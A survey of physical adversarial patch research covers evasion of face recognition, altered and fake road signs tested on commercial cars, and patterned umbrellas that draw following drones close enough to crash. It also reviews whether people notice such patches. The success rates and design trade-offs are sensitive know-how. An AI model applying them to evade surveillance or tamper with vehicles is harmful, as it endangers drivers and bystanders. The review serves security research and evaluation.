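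A phone in front of the mouth hides part of the face, which could cause some failures by itself. The team report that the camera still "correctly detected" people when the screen was black, white or filled with a random pattern, but they give no figures for these controls.

The attack made the camera fail to recognise people it should have recognised. At a door, this only locks the wearer out. Someone avoiding surveillance has to escape recognition repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 56% chance of success, the wearer would escape five times in a row only about 5.5% of the time. The chance would be higher if some patterns worked much more reliably than others.

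### Altered speed signs and a production car

In the first of the car tests, reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a production car past a mixture of normal and altered speed limit signs on a test track in the Negev desert. Their program could change the whole face of a sign, but only in shades of grey, and they thought people might mistake the result for wear or sun damage.

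About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car. Before they began, the team had expected fewer than 5% of attacks to transfer to it. But they tested only their best candidates, so a typical altered sign would probably do worse. They generated about 1,500 designs, displayed them on a television and photographed the screen from various angles. They kept roughly 100 that nearly always fooled a second classifier, and printed only some of those.

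The figure also depends on what Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success. The car sometimes read the true limit and sometimes the attacker's chosen limit. Sometimes it did not react to the sign, and sometimes its sign reader froze for about a minute. They counted a freeze as a success, because it disrupted the system, and no reaction as a failure, because ignoring an altered sign is a reasonable response. An attacker who wanted to hide a speed limit would count no reaction as a success.

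The successful signs worked on almost every lap, at 30 to 70 km/h and over several hours of changing light, which is good evidence that the errors were not flukes. But the team tested only one car, which they did not name, and they could not explain the freezes because they had no access to the model it runs.

Morgulis and colleagues also describe how Tencent's Keen Security Lab set off a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car. The lab also found that stickers on the road might create a false lane, but had not demonstrated this in real driving.

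### Thirty attacks on four cars

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested four cars and found that most attacks failed completely. They chose the cars from five recent models by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but did not reveal which four. One car could recognise only stop signs, two could recognise only speed limit signs, and one could recognise both.

Wang and colleagues tried to hide the signs with three published attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. One was a version of RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The other two, SIB and FTE, also use computed patterns. They made each attack separately on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then drove each car towards the signs three times. Every car displayed the unaltered signs correctly every time. The table gives the number of successful runs.

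| Attack | Made on | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2 to 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Two of the 30 sign-and-car combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models. FTE had the best previous record, with a rate of 89.8% and a successful test on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

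Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because no code was public, but on research models their versions did about as well as the originals or better. They ran each combination only three times, though, and an attack that works half the time would have a 12.5% chance of failing all three runs. A few of the 28 failed combinations might therefore succeed occasionally, but after 84 failures in 84 runs, it is very unlikely that many of them would.

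The two successful attacks hid the stop sign from that one car model in every run, which matters to its owners. RP2 had transferred to research models only 18.9% of the time, so a commercial product can be easier to fool than a research model. Wang and colleagues could not establish why, but they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer models.

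The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car with a sign reader sold by all five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### How a car's memory changes the test

To find out why the attacks failed, Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars stored a sign they had detected. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the cars still behaved as if the sign were there in every run, while Car 1 never did. Software that tracks an object from frame to frame usually discards it within about three seconds, so this is a different kind of memory, tied to a place on the road.

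Because of this memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach. Wang and colleagues' full estimate of its chance of success also takes account of the car's speed:

$$\text{success per approach} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here *d* is the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign. This distance is divided into *n* equal stretches, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack hides the sign. The car's speed is *v*, and *t* is the minimum time the car must detect a sign to store it in memory.

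The attack is less likely to succeed at low speed, because the car has more chances to store the sign. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames over 30 metres, and the car needs half a second to store it. At 48 km/h the car has about 4.5 chances, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.9<sup>4.5</sup>, or about 62%. At 8 km/h it has about 27 chances, and the probability falls to about 6%. Wang and colleagues drove at 8 km/h, the limit in the rooftop car park they used. By this formula, their test was much harder for the attacker than normal driving would be, at least for the three cars with a memory.

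Memory cannot fully explain the failures. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it had no such memory, and the only car that the attacks fooled did have it. The attacks may have transferred badly to most of the cars' models.

Memory helps an attacker who wants to fake a sign. Wang and colleagues used SIB to compare hiding a sign with faking one on a research model that the attacker knew. Hiding worked in 87.1% of frames, about three times as often as faking a stop sign. Measured per approach, faking was more successful, at an estimated 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On six other research models, the estimates were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding. All four estimates depend on an assumption about *t*, because the experiments showed that one second is long enough but did not establish the minimum.

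A defence against fake signs has to work throughout the car's approach, whereas a defence against hiding attacks only has to let the car detect the sign once. Attacks that turn one speed limit into another, like those of Morgulis and colleagues, have to work in the last stretch before the sign if later readings replace the stored one, and in the first stretch if they don't. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the cars replace stored readings.

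### Fake signs on two commercial cars

Wang and colleagues had tested fake signs only on research models. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on two commercial cars and reported a success rate of 97%. They used a diffusion model to generate pictures meant to resemble logos or graffiti but to make the cars detect traffic signs.

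The researchers tested a fake 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a fake "children crossing" sign. They placed the pictures straight ahead or beside the road and drove past ten times in each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the car's displays. After every run they drove away from the site and checked that the car's memory was clear, so one detection could not count twice.

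This is the strongest published result here for a patch designed to look ordinary. The contrast with the 6.67% for hiding does not show that ordinary-looking patches work better on cars, because the two studies had different goals and attacks. Ma and colleagues did not test the cars with a noise patch that imitates a sign, or with an ordinary logo of similar shape and colour. Without the logo test, it is hard to tell how easily these sign-recognition systems make such mistakes when there is no attack.

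The drives took place on a sunny afternoon, but Ma and colleagues also tested a research detector at night. It reported their fake stop sign in 47.8% of frames, compared with 85.4% in sunshine. The lower rate could still be enough for a car that needs only one detection.

The researchers recorded what the cars displayed but not whether they slowed down. The only evidence on braking comes from a simulator, where the fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

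### An umbrella that draws drones closer

Some consumer drones follow their owner and film from a fixed distance. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used umbrellas printed with computed patterns to make such drones fly too close. These drones typically estimate distance from the size of the box their software draws around the person. If the software draws the box around a small part of the umbrella instead, the box shrinks, and the drone moves closer to compensate.

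The team tested three products, with ten flights each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within | Flights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 9 m | 60 |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 m | 30 |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 0.5 m | 0 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | 0.5 m | 60 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | 0.5 m | 80 |

At half a metre, the drone can hit the umbrella and crash. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones, unlike the Mini 4 Pro, have no check on their tracking software.

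Only one of the umbrella designs fooled the drones, and its pattern had come to resemble a standing person. That would fit the idea that patches transfer when they contain features that other models also use. But the test can't separate this explanation from the one Xie and colleagues suggest, which is that the other designs might have failed because they were made on an older type of network, while the successful one was made on a transformer.

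The paper gives no drone results for an ordinary umbrella, which would also hide much of the person. However, a recording from the Mini 4 Pro's controller shows the tracking box shrinking onto part of the pattern, so in that flight at least, the umbrella did more than block the view.

### Use outside research

All of these results come from researchers' experiments, so they don't show how often people have used patches against commercial systems outside research. None of the experiments tested passport gates or face unlock on phones. The closest evidence for phones is informal, from several of Borsukiewicz and colleagues' volunteers who reported that they could not unlock their phones while wearing face paint.

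## How well people notice each kind

An attack that fools a camera can still fail if a guard, driver or passer-by steps in. To do so, the person must notice the patch, find it odd, suspect an attack and decide to act, and they may stop at any of these steps. People notice a large cartoon on a T-shirt, but few find it odd. A driver may think a road sign looks strange without suspecting tampering, and a guard who suspects an attack may still let the visitor through.

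In most studies of human judgement, participants judge only whether a patch looks odd, usually by saying how "natural" or "realistic" it is. Many papers include no test on people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 physical attacks, 20 of which their designers called natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 papers included no experiment to support the claim, and only five included a test on people.

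### Eyeglass designs

Sharif and colleagues ran the largest study, using their eyeglass frames. They recruited 301 people in the United States, aged 18 to 73, through an online service and told them that they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 attack designs in random order and labelled each one as real or algorithmically generated. Participants therefore judged whether the glasses looked odd, without being told about an attack.

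All the glasses had the same shape, and the pictures were neither photo-realistic nor three-dimensional, so even the real designs looked somewhat artificial. The team therefore did not expect participants to label all of these real. They counted attack designs as inconspicuous if participants labelled them real about as often as the real designs, with no statistically significant difference.

The table compares pairs of groups. The percentages show how often participants labelled each group's designs real.

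| First group | Labelled real (%) | Second group | Labelled real (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real designs | 61 | All attack designs from the generator | 47 | 1.71 |
| Generator, digital attacks | 49 | 2016 method, digital attacks | 31 | 2.19 |
| Generator, physical attacks | 45 | 2016 method, physical attacks | 34 | 1.59 |
| Generator, digital attacks | 49 | Generator, also evading an attack detector | 43 | 1.28 |
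| Generator, dodging for one person | 52 | Generator, dodging for many people | 38 | 1.80 |

The odds of a "real" label are the share of designs that participants labelled real divided by the share that they did not. These odds are 61/39, or about 1.56, for the real designs and 47/53, or about 0.89, for the generator's designs. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.76, which probably differs from the published 1.71 because of rounding. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Participants were about 1.3 times as likely to label a real design real as they were to label a generated one real, since 61 divided by 47 is 1.3. The paper's caption incorrectly uses the odds ratio of 1.71 for this comparison.

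As a group, the generator's designs failed the team's own test of inconspicuousness, because the gap between 61% and 47% is statistically significant. Some individual designs did much better. Participants labelled the most convincing half of the real designs as real at least 60% of the time, and 26% of the generator's digital designs and 14% of its designs for physical attacks reached that level. About half would have reached it if they had been indistinguishable from real designs. An attacker needs only one convincing pair, but that pair also has to work on camera, and the team chose which designs to print by attack strength.

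The 2016 method was not designed to imitate real glasses, but participants still accepted its physical attack frames as real about a third of the time. People seem fairly tolerant of abstract patterns on glasses.

### Smaller rating studies

Three studies compared generated pictures with noise patches. Lapid and colleagues showed 40 people nine patches, three each from their own query-based search, Hu and colleagues' GAN pictures, and Thys and colleagues' noise. The team defined a natural image as one that looks authentic, with realistic lighting and structure. Participants rated each patch's naturalness from 1 to 7, and the team converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100.

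The team that made patches with Stable Diffusion showed 114 people examples of what it meant by natural, then asked them to label pictures natural or unnatural. The team behind the artwork patch asked 20 people aged 19 to 59, none of whom knew the subject, to score each patch from 0 to 100% for looking natural and having no conspicuous pattern.

| Patch | 40 viewers, average rating, rescaled to 0–100 | 114 viewers, share answering "natural" (%) | 20 viewers, average score (%) |
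|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' noise | 14.6 | 2.63 | 15 |
| Hu and colleagues' GAN pictures | 59.6 | 14.03 | 47.75 |
| The testing team's own patches | 72.3 | 69.29 | 94.45 |
| Real photograph | Not reported | 99.99 | Not reported |

(With 114 viewers, one vote is worth almost a full percentage point, so 99.99% presumably means that everyone answered "natural".)

All three groups of viewers found the generated pictures more natural than the noise. This is the best evidence that a recognisable picture looks more ordinary to people, and it doesn't depend on the details of any one questionnaire. The ranking of the newer methods is less reliable, because each team chose which patches to show and its own patches came first in its own study. In Lapid and colleagues' study, Hu and colleagues' three pictures scored 25, 54 and 100, so three different pictures could easily have reversed the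 order of the top two methods.

In the 114-person study, viewers also chose which looked more natural, a diffusion picture or a GAN picture made for the same detector. Between 64% and 93% chose the diffusion picture, depending on the detector. Because viewers only compared the two, the picture they chose could still have looked odd.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be compared

Hu and colleagues' method scored 14 in one study and 60 in another. The studies may have used different pictures, but the scoring alone could produce a large gap. If every viewer finds a picture slightly unnatural and rates it 3 on a scale of 1 to 7, it scores 33 when the scale is converted to 0 to 100. If the same viewers can only answer "natural" or "unnatural", they all answer "unnatural" and the picture scores 0.

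A score can also depend on what else is in the survey. In Lapid and colleagues' results, one patch scored exactly 0 and another exactly 100. If the team had simply converted the ratings to a 0-to-100 scale, all 40 people would have had to give the first patch the lowest rating and the second the highest. More probably, the team set the worst of the nine patches to 0 and the best to 100. A patch's score could then change if the team replaced one of the others, even if nobody changed their opinion of it. Sharif and colleagues noticed a related effect in the judgements themselves, with participants less willing to accept real glasses when the attack glasses were inconspicuous.

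*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) instead counts a patch as realistic if at least eight of ten people judge that it blends naturally into the scene. With so few judges, luck plays a large part. A patch that 70% of all viewers would say blends in has only about a 38% chance of passing.

### Worn, shadowed and laser-lit signs

Irshad and colleagues asked 32 people, aged 23 to 35, to rate road signs from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Seventeen of them had a background in computer vision. Each participant rated ten groups of pictures, each containing a real sign and three attacked versions, in random order and without labels.

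| Sign | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 4.17 | 1.13 |
| Simulated wear | 3.66 | 1.26 |
| Laser beam | 2.17 | 1.23 |
| Shadow | 1.66 | 1.03 |

The researchers describe simulated wear as closely matching the realism of real signs, but its rating was half a point lower. Their statistical test shows only that the four kinds of sign did not all get similar ratings, not that viewers failed to tell simulated wear from real signs.

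The shadow's last place is more surprising, because shadows on road signs are common. But participants rated simulated shadows, which the researchers describe as simpler in shape than real ones. A dark triangle in an image file may look pasted on, while a real shadow of the same shape has soft edges and continues onto whatever is behind the sign. The low rating shows that a patch imitating a natural effect can still look unnatural, but it is weak evidence of how a driver would see a real shadow.

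### How the setting changes a rating

Li and colleagues' benchmark is the most systematic test of what makes an attack look natural. They used a driving simulator to make 2,688 pictures of vehicles, some unaltered, some with harmless paintwork and the rest with one of five published attacks. They recruited 126 people on a university campus. Participants looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. At least ten people rated each picture.

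Unaltered vehicles averaged 3.93 out of 5 for naturalness, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. The unaltered vehicles probably scored below 5 because the whole scene was simulated, so their average is a better benchmark for the attacks than a perfect score.

Changing the distance, camera angle or lighting raised an attack's naturalness rating by up to 34.73%. Attacks generally looked more natural from further away and in brighter light, while the background made no significant difference. Three of the attacks disguise their patterns with a picture, such as a bird or the cartoon character Pikachu. Replacing that picture with a cat, the most natural of the ten tested, raised their ratings by only 5% to 8%.

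Viewing distance and angle can change which attack people find more natural. Participants rated an attack called UPC as more natural than another called AdvCam overall, but less natural at 10 metres and from some angles. Two teams could therefore test the same attacks fairly and reach opposite conclusions because they placed the camera differently. Li and colleagues recommend reporting ratings under several conditions.

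Participants gave lower ratings when their gaze, recorded by an eye tracker, was more concentrated or stayed more on the vehicle. This could mean that odd patterns attract attention, or that people find more faults in whatever they look at closely. One of the five attacks, DAS, was meant to avoid human attention, but participants' gaze patterns for it did not differ noticeably from those for the other four.

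### Formulas that stand in for viewers

Ratings take time and money to collect, so some researchers use a formula instead. Two common ones are SSIM, which measures how closely the structure of an altered image matches the original, and LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images. Li and colleagues checked both against their participants' ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 if a formula ranks the pictures as people do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.46 for SSIM and 0.11 for LPIPS.

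Li and colleagues then trained a model on the ratings and gaze data. The model scored 0.75 on simulator images but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs, so it is not yet a good replacement for asking people.

SSIM is a weak measure of naturalness because it penalises any change, however ordinary. A sign with convincing rust differs more from the clean original than a sign with a small square of noise in one corner. Irshad and colleagues used SSIM as a stand-in for realism when they varied the strength of their simulated wear, but the ratings they collected from 32 people are much better evidence of realism.

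### Noticing a patch

A patch can look unnatural in a close-up and still escape notice in a busy scene. *IAP* (2025) tested more directly whether people noticed a patch, using one whose changes were meant to be too faint to see. All 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial attacks. Each saw 20 pairs of one clean and one attacked image, and could mark the left image, the right image, both or neither as adversarial.

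Participants identified the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs with the faint patch and 94.5% of pairs with a patch from an older method. The higher figure suggests that people nearly always find a conspicuous computed patch when they know to look for one. But unlike a passer-by, the participants knew that attacks were present and could compare the image with a clean copy. The faint patch usually escapes notice even though it doesn't resemble an ordinary object, but changes that small often stop working once printed.

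*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) used driving videos, which are closer to what a driver sees. The attack targets software that finds lane markings. In a simulated town, sunlight passed through two slits in a panel and cast bright stripes next to the real markings. The researchers report that participants did not notice the attack, which they present as evidence of stealth. They limit that conclusion to the stripes, since a driver might still see the panel.

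The simulated car averaged only 8 to 10 km/h, so viewers had more time to examine the road than they would at normal speed. The meaning of "noticing" is less clear, because a viewer may see the stripes clearly but take them for lane markings. In that case, the attack has succeeded because the stripes look ordinary.

### Suspecting an attack

An odd appearance is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary things often look odd too. In Sharif and colleagues' study, participants labelled 39% of the real eyeglass designs as generated. Suppose a guard watches 1,000 people in patterned glasses, one of whom is wearing attack frames, and stops everyone whose glasses look generated. At the rates in that study, the guard would stop about 390 innocent people and have a 55% chance of stopping the attacker. That many false stops would be unworkable at a checkpoint, so the guard would need some other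 reason for suspicion.

In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers care too much about hiding attacks from people, since most access-control systems are unattended. Anyone nearby would see their own attack, AdvColor, which shines coloured light on a printed photograph of a face so that the system accepts it as a live person.

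In one survey, 40 people working in industry, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw examples of published attacks with descriptions and success rates. Some attacks made faint changes to every pixel, and others were visible, including patches. Of the participants, 78% thought the visible attacks were more harmful in the real world, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. Participants rated AdvColor, other colour changes and patches as the three most harmful attacks and also the three easiest to see.

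Participants said they worried most about attacks that are cheap and easy to repeat. Visible attacks tend to be both, so visibility itself may not make an attack more dangerous. Participants considered patches less threatening than AdvColor because a patch needs careful computation and placement. The comparison also favoured AdvColor because its inventors wrote the survey and described how well their attack worked.

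Half of the participants said that customers had already reported problems with perceptible attacks. These reports are second-hand and cover many kinds of attack, so they are not evidence that anyone has used a patch outside research. The survey also asked people to assess threats as professionals, not whether they would become suspicious of a stranger's glasses.

### Deciding to act

In two studies of driver assistance, participants said whether they would take over the driving. One of them, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), uses a patch on the road that looks like dirt to fool software that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. Participants looked at a series of images from the approach to the patch and said for each one whether they would take control.

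Even with the most conspicuous version, which had dense white marks, fewer than 25% of participants would have taken over driving before the attack began to affect the car. Fewer than 20% would have done so 2.5 to 3 seconds before it succeeded, early enough to prevent the damage. In some of the other cases the rate was below 15%, and those participants would also have taken over for a clean patch of road. The marks were easy to see, but most people apparently did not expect the car to have trouble with dirt.

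By contrast, 80% of participants in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) said they would take over driving when they saw a physical patch in highway videos. The study tested attacks on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. When patches were inserted digitally into the camera's images, fewer participants chose to take over as the patches became fainter.

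The difference between 80% and less than 25% fits the idea that people ignore a strange mark if it has an ordinary explanation. But the two studies used different attacks, roads and kinds of footage, so the patch's appearance may not explain the difference. A fair test would show the same drivers a dirt-like patch and a noise patch of equal size in the same place.

### The missing test

None of these studies tested whether unsuspecting guards, drivers or passers-by notice a real patch. Participants knew they had to rate, compare or respond to pictures, which probably made them more alert than people going about their day. Their answers may therefore overstate how often people would notice a patch in practice.

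Showing a patch on its own could cause the opposite error, because a picture that looks natural on a screen may look out of place where the attacker puts it. Lapid and colleagues' definition of naturalness covers lighting and structure but not the setting.

A better experiment would send volunteers past working guards who had agreed to take part in research but did not know when or how. Some volunteers would wear noise patches, some generated pictures and some ordinary printed clothes. The researchers would count how often the guards stopped each group, then ask the guards what they had noticed, whether it seemed odd and what they thought it was for. The group in ordinary clothes is needed to show how often guards stop people who are not carrying out an attack.

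## Whether looking ordinary costs attack strength

People find recognisable pictures more ordinary than noise, so an attacker who wants to avoid attention would choose a picture if it worked equally well. Researchers usually assume that it works less well. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *CNCA* that there is "inevitably a trade-off" between naturalness and attack performance, because the more natural a pattern has to look, the fewer patterns the program can choose from.

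### The subset argument

Their reasoning amounts to a short argument:

1. A patch that looks natural is still a patch, so the natural-looking patches of a given size, *N*, are a subset of all possible patches of that size, *P*.
2. The strongest patch in a subset cannot beat the strongest patch in the whole set, because it belongs to the whole set too.
3. Requiring a patch to look natural therefore cannot raise the maximum attack strength.

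In symbols, with *S(p)* for the strength of patch *p*:

$$\max_{p \in N} S(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in P} S(p)$$

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a natural-looking patch can't be stronger than the strongest noise patch. The two could be equally strong, so a trade-off between looking natural and attack strength isn't inevitable.

The argument also assumes that both patches are the same size, target the same model and come from attackers with the same access to it. A large flower can easily be a stronger attack than a small square of noise. An attacker gets only the best patch the search finds, never the strongest one possible, and a smaller set of patches may be easier to search.

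The last assumption is that the program maximises strength where the attacker will use the patch. Suppose the best noise patch fools the attacker's substitute model on 95% of images and the real target on 40%, while the best flower fools the substitute on 85% and the target on 60%. An unrestricted program picks the noise because it uses only the substitute's scores, so a program restricted to flowers does better on the real target. The inequality still holds for the target, since the unrestricted program could also have picked the flower, but that program maximised strength on the substitute instead.

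### Resemblance to a chosen picture

The most direct way to measure the cost is to vary naturalness within one method. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *MVPatch*, did this with patches that hide people from detectors. Their program starts from random noise and changes the pixels to minimise

$$L = L_{obj} + \lambda L_{sim} + 2.5\,L_{tv} + 0.01\,L_{nps}$$

Here *L<sub>obj</sub>* is the average objectness score from five YOLO detectors, and *L<sub>sim</sub>* is the squared difference between the patch and a chosen picture. The last two terms penalise speckle and unprintable colours. A higher *λ* keeps the patch closer to the picture.

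Their naturalness score is 100 for the picture and 0 for a grey square or random noise, so it measures how closely a patch resembles the picture, not what people think of the patch. The table gives mAP averaged over eight detectors, three of which they had not used to make the patches; lower values mean stronger attacks. The *λ* = 0 figure averages their separate results for a meaningless patch on the same detectors.

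| Patch | Naturalness score | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, not optimised | 0 | 75.09 |
| Chosen picture, not optimised | 100 | 65.70 |
| *λ* = 0 | Not reported | 25.35 |
| *λ* = 1 | 35.59 | 32.30 |
| *λ* = 1.25 | 42.11 | 32.19 |
| *λ* = 1.5 | 56.77 | 34.39 |
| *λ* = 1.75 | 62.48 | 33.13 |
| *λ* = 2 | 68.14 | 33.98 |
| *λ* = 2.25 | 72.97 | 37.49 |
| *λ* = 2.5 | 76.08 | 36.63 |
| *λ* = 2.75 | 78.94 | 37.46 |
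| *λ* = 3 | 81.01 | 39.69 |

A more natural look weakened the attack, but most of its effect remained. Without the naturalness term (*λ* = 0), optimisation brought mAP 40 points below that of the unaltered picture. Raising *λ* to 1 shrank this gap by about 7 points, and raising it to 3 shrank it by about another 7, to 26.

Three of the eight steps from *λ* = 1 to *λ* = 3 go the wrong way, with a more natural patch doing slightly better. Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of a point or so are probably luck. (They also give detector-by-detector results for a patch that they describe as having *λ* = 2.5. These average 32.19%, the figure in the table for 1.25, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

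The choice of loss affected attack strength more than the naturalness weight did. When Zhou and colleagues minimised the highest of the five detectors' scores instead of the average, the attack weakened and mAP rose from about 32% to about 51%, although the two patches resembled the picture almost equally closely.

### Vehicle textures

Lyu and colleagues varied naturalness in a different way. They covered a simulated car with a texture from Stable Diffusion, which is larger than a usual patch. They kept the text prompt fixed and optimised a second list of numbers, added to the model's input, to hide the car from YOLOv3. They clipped each number to a range from −*τ* to *τ*. A small *τ* keeps the texture close to what the prompt describes.

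The table shows the results for the prompt "yellow black graffiti". The detector's average precision for an ordinary car was 0.712. Viewers scored the textures for how natural they looked and how well they fitted the prompt.

| Limit *τ* | Viewers' score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.79 | 0.606 |
| 0.5 | 3.54 | 0.449 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.479 |
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 0.481 |
| None | 1.71 | 0.520 |

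The results show a trade-off only when the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which made the texture less natural and the attack stronger. Every further increase made the attack weaker. The best possible textures can't get weaker as the limit rises, because every texture available at a limit of 0.5 is also available with no limit. The best texture with no limit must therefore score 0.449 or lower, but the program found one that scored 0.520.

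The search therefore did not reach the maximum. It may have settled on a local optimum, or it may have fitted the training images too closely to do well on new ones. Raising the limit above 0.5 would not help an attacker using this method.

The subject of the texture had only a small effect. Three prompts for natural objects gave weaker attacks than three abstract ones, with average precision about 0.03 higher, but "snake texture" (0.486) gave a stronger attack than "colorful graffiti" (0.508).

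### Simulated damage

The attack that adds rust and cracks to road signs has a strength setting that limits how much the program can vary the damage. Irshad and colleagues report that as they raised this setting, the success rate rose steadily and the signs looked less like the clean originals. They chose a maximum that gave about 98% success.

Part of that rise may come from the search itself, because a higher maximum also allows more tries, from 30 at the lowest setting to 450 at the highest. If every try had a 1% chance of success, however strong the damage, the attack would still succeed on 26% of signs after 30 tries and 99% after 450. To measure how much realism weakens the attack, the researchers would have to allow the same number of tries at every setting.

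Simulated wear also beat shadows and laser beams on both success rate and viewers' ratings. This doesn't contradict the subset argument, because neither the set of wear changes nor the set of lighting changes contains the other. Wear also noticeably changed more of the pixels, about 35% compared with 27% for both shadows and laser beams.

### Colour limits on glasses

In 2019, Sharif and colleagues ran a digital test that comes close to the conditions of the subset argument. They ran four attacks on the same face models using eyeglass frames, with full knowledge of the model. In three of the attacks, the program started with frames in one solid colour. It could change each colour value by up to 12% of its full range in the first, by up to 47% in the second, and without limit in the third. The fourth attack used their generator of realistic frames. The table gives impersonation success rates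 in per cent.

| Model | Up to 12% | Up to 47% | Any colours | Realistic frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG, 143 people | 3 | 82 | 98 | 88 |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 13 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 11 | 78 | 88 | 90 |

Realism lowered the attack success rate by ten percentage points on one model and made no measurable difference on the other three. The ten-point gap is uncertain, with standard errors of 5 points for the realistic frames and 2 for those with free colours. On two models, both kinds of frame succeeded every time, so the test was too easy to reveal a difference.

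Limiting the colour change weakened the attack without making the glasses look more real. Viewers labelled 30% of the designs with the 47% limit as real, compared with 31% of those with free colours and 49% of the generator's digital designs. A restriction can therefore cost strength and buy no naturalness at all. (The program also had only 100 steps under the 12% limit, compared with 300 for the other two, which may account for some of its failures.)

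### Searching with few queries

An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores has a much harder search, and here a restriction can help. The eyeglass frames of 2016 cover about 6.5% of a face photograph. On a photograph 224 pixels square, the size that the VGG models take, the number of colour values to choose is

$$224 \times 224 \times 0.065 \times 3 \approx 9{,}800$$

The simplest way to estimate a gradient from queries is to change one value at a time and record how the score changes. That takes about 9,800 queries per step, or nearly three million for the 2016 method's maximum of 300 steps. Wei and colleagues choose only two numbers to place a cartoon sticker, and their successful attacks on FaceNet took 478 queries on average.

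This comparison makes searching for colours look harder than it is, because a program can change many colours at once. The 2016 search for colours that fooled Face++ needed fewer queries than the sticker search, although Face++ only had to distinguish between ten people.

Lapid and colleagues provide better evidence, because they gave both kinds of search the same access to the same detectors. On YOLOv3-tiny, noise was stronger than a generated picture when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but weaker when the attacker could only query it. The strongest patch was still a noise patch, but the query search didn't find it.

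### Stickers against hats and glasses

Some results seem to show that ordinary pictures make stronger attacks than optimised patterns. Wei and colleagues compared their stickers with Komkov and Petiushko's printed hat sticker, AdvHat, and with computed eyeglass frames. The table gives dodging success rates in per cent.

| Attack | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon sticker | 76.26 | 64.08 | 69.82 |
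| AdvHat | 28.85 | 10.36 | 26.66 |
| Eyeglass frames | 21.21 | 10.63 | 9.83 |

The sticker search could query the target model, but the hat stickers and glasses came from white-box attacks on other models and had to transfer to the target. Wei and colleagues explain that no physical black-box attacks on face recognition existed for comparison, and that estimating gradients for so many pixels would take too many queries. That is a good reason for the choice, but the table still compares direct search with transfer.

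In the 2023 follow-up by Wei, Ruan and colleagues, stickers placed without querying the target succeeded against CosFace on only 17.5% of faces, a lower rate than AdvHat's. The two studies used different set-ups, so their rates are only loosely comparable, but most of the stickers' advantage seems to come from querying the target.

The sticker in the table was also the best of the three that they tried.

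### Realistic glasses on camera

The realistic glasses of 2019 are a harder case, because they looked more natural than the 2016 frames and were also much stronger when people wore them. But the two methods were about equally strong in image files, so the advantage must come from something that happens between the file and the camera.

The generator benefited from better fitting and from the selection of the best designs, and colour may also have helped. Before training it, Sharif and colleagues printed and photographed a colour chart, then replaced every colour in their pictures of real glasses with the closest one the printer could produce. The generator therefore learned realistic designs and printable colours from the same pictures.

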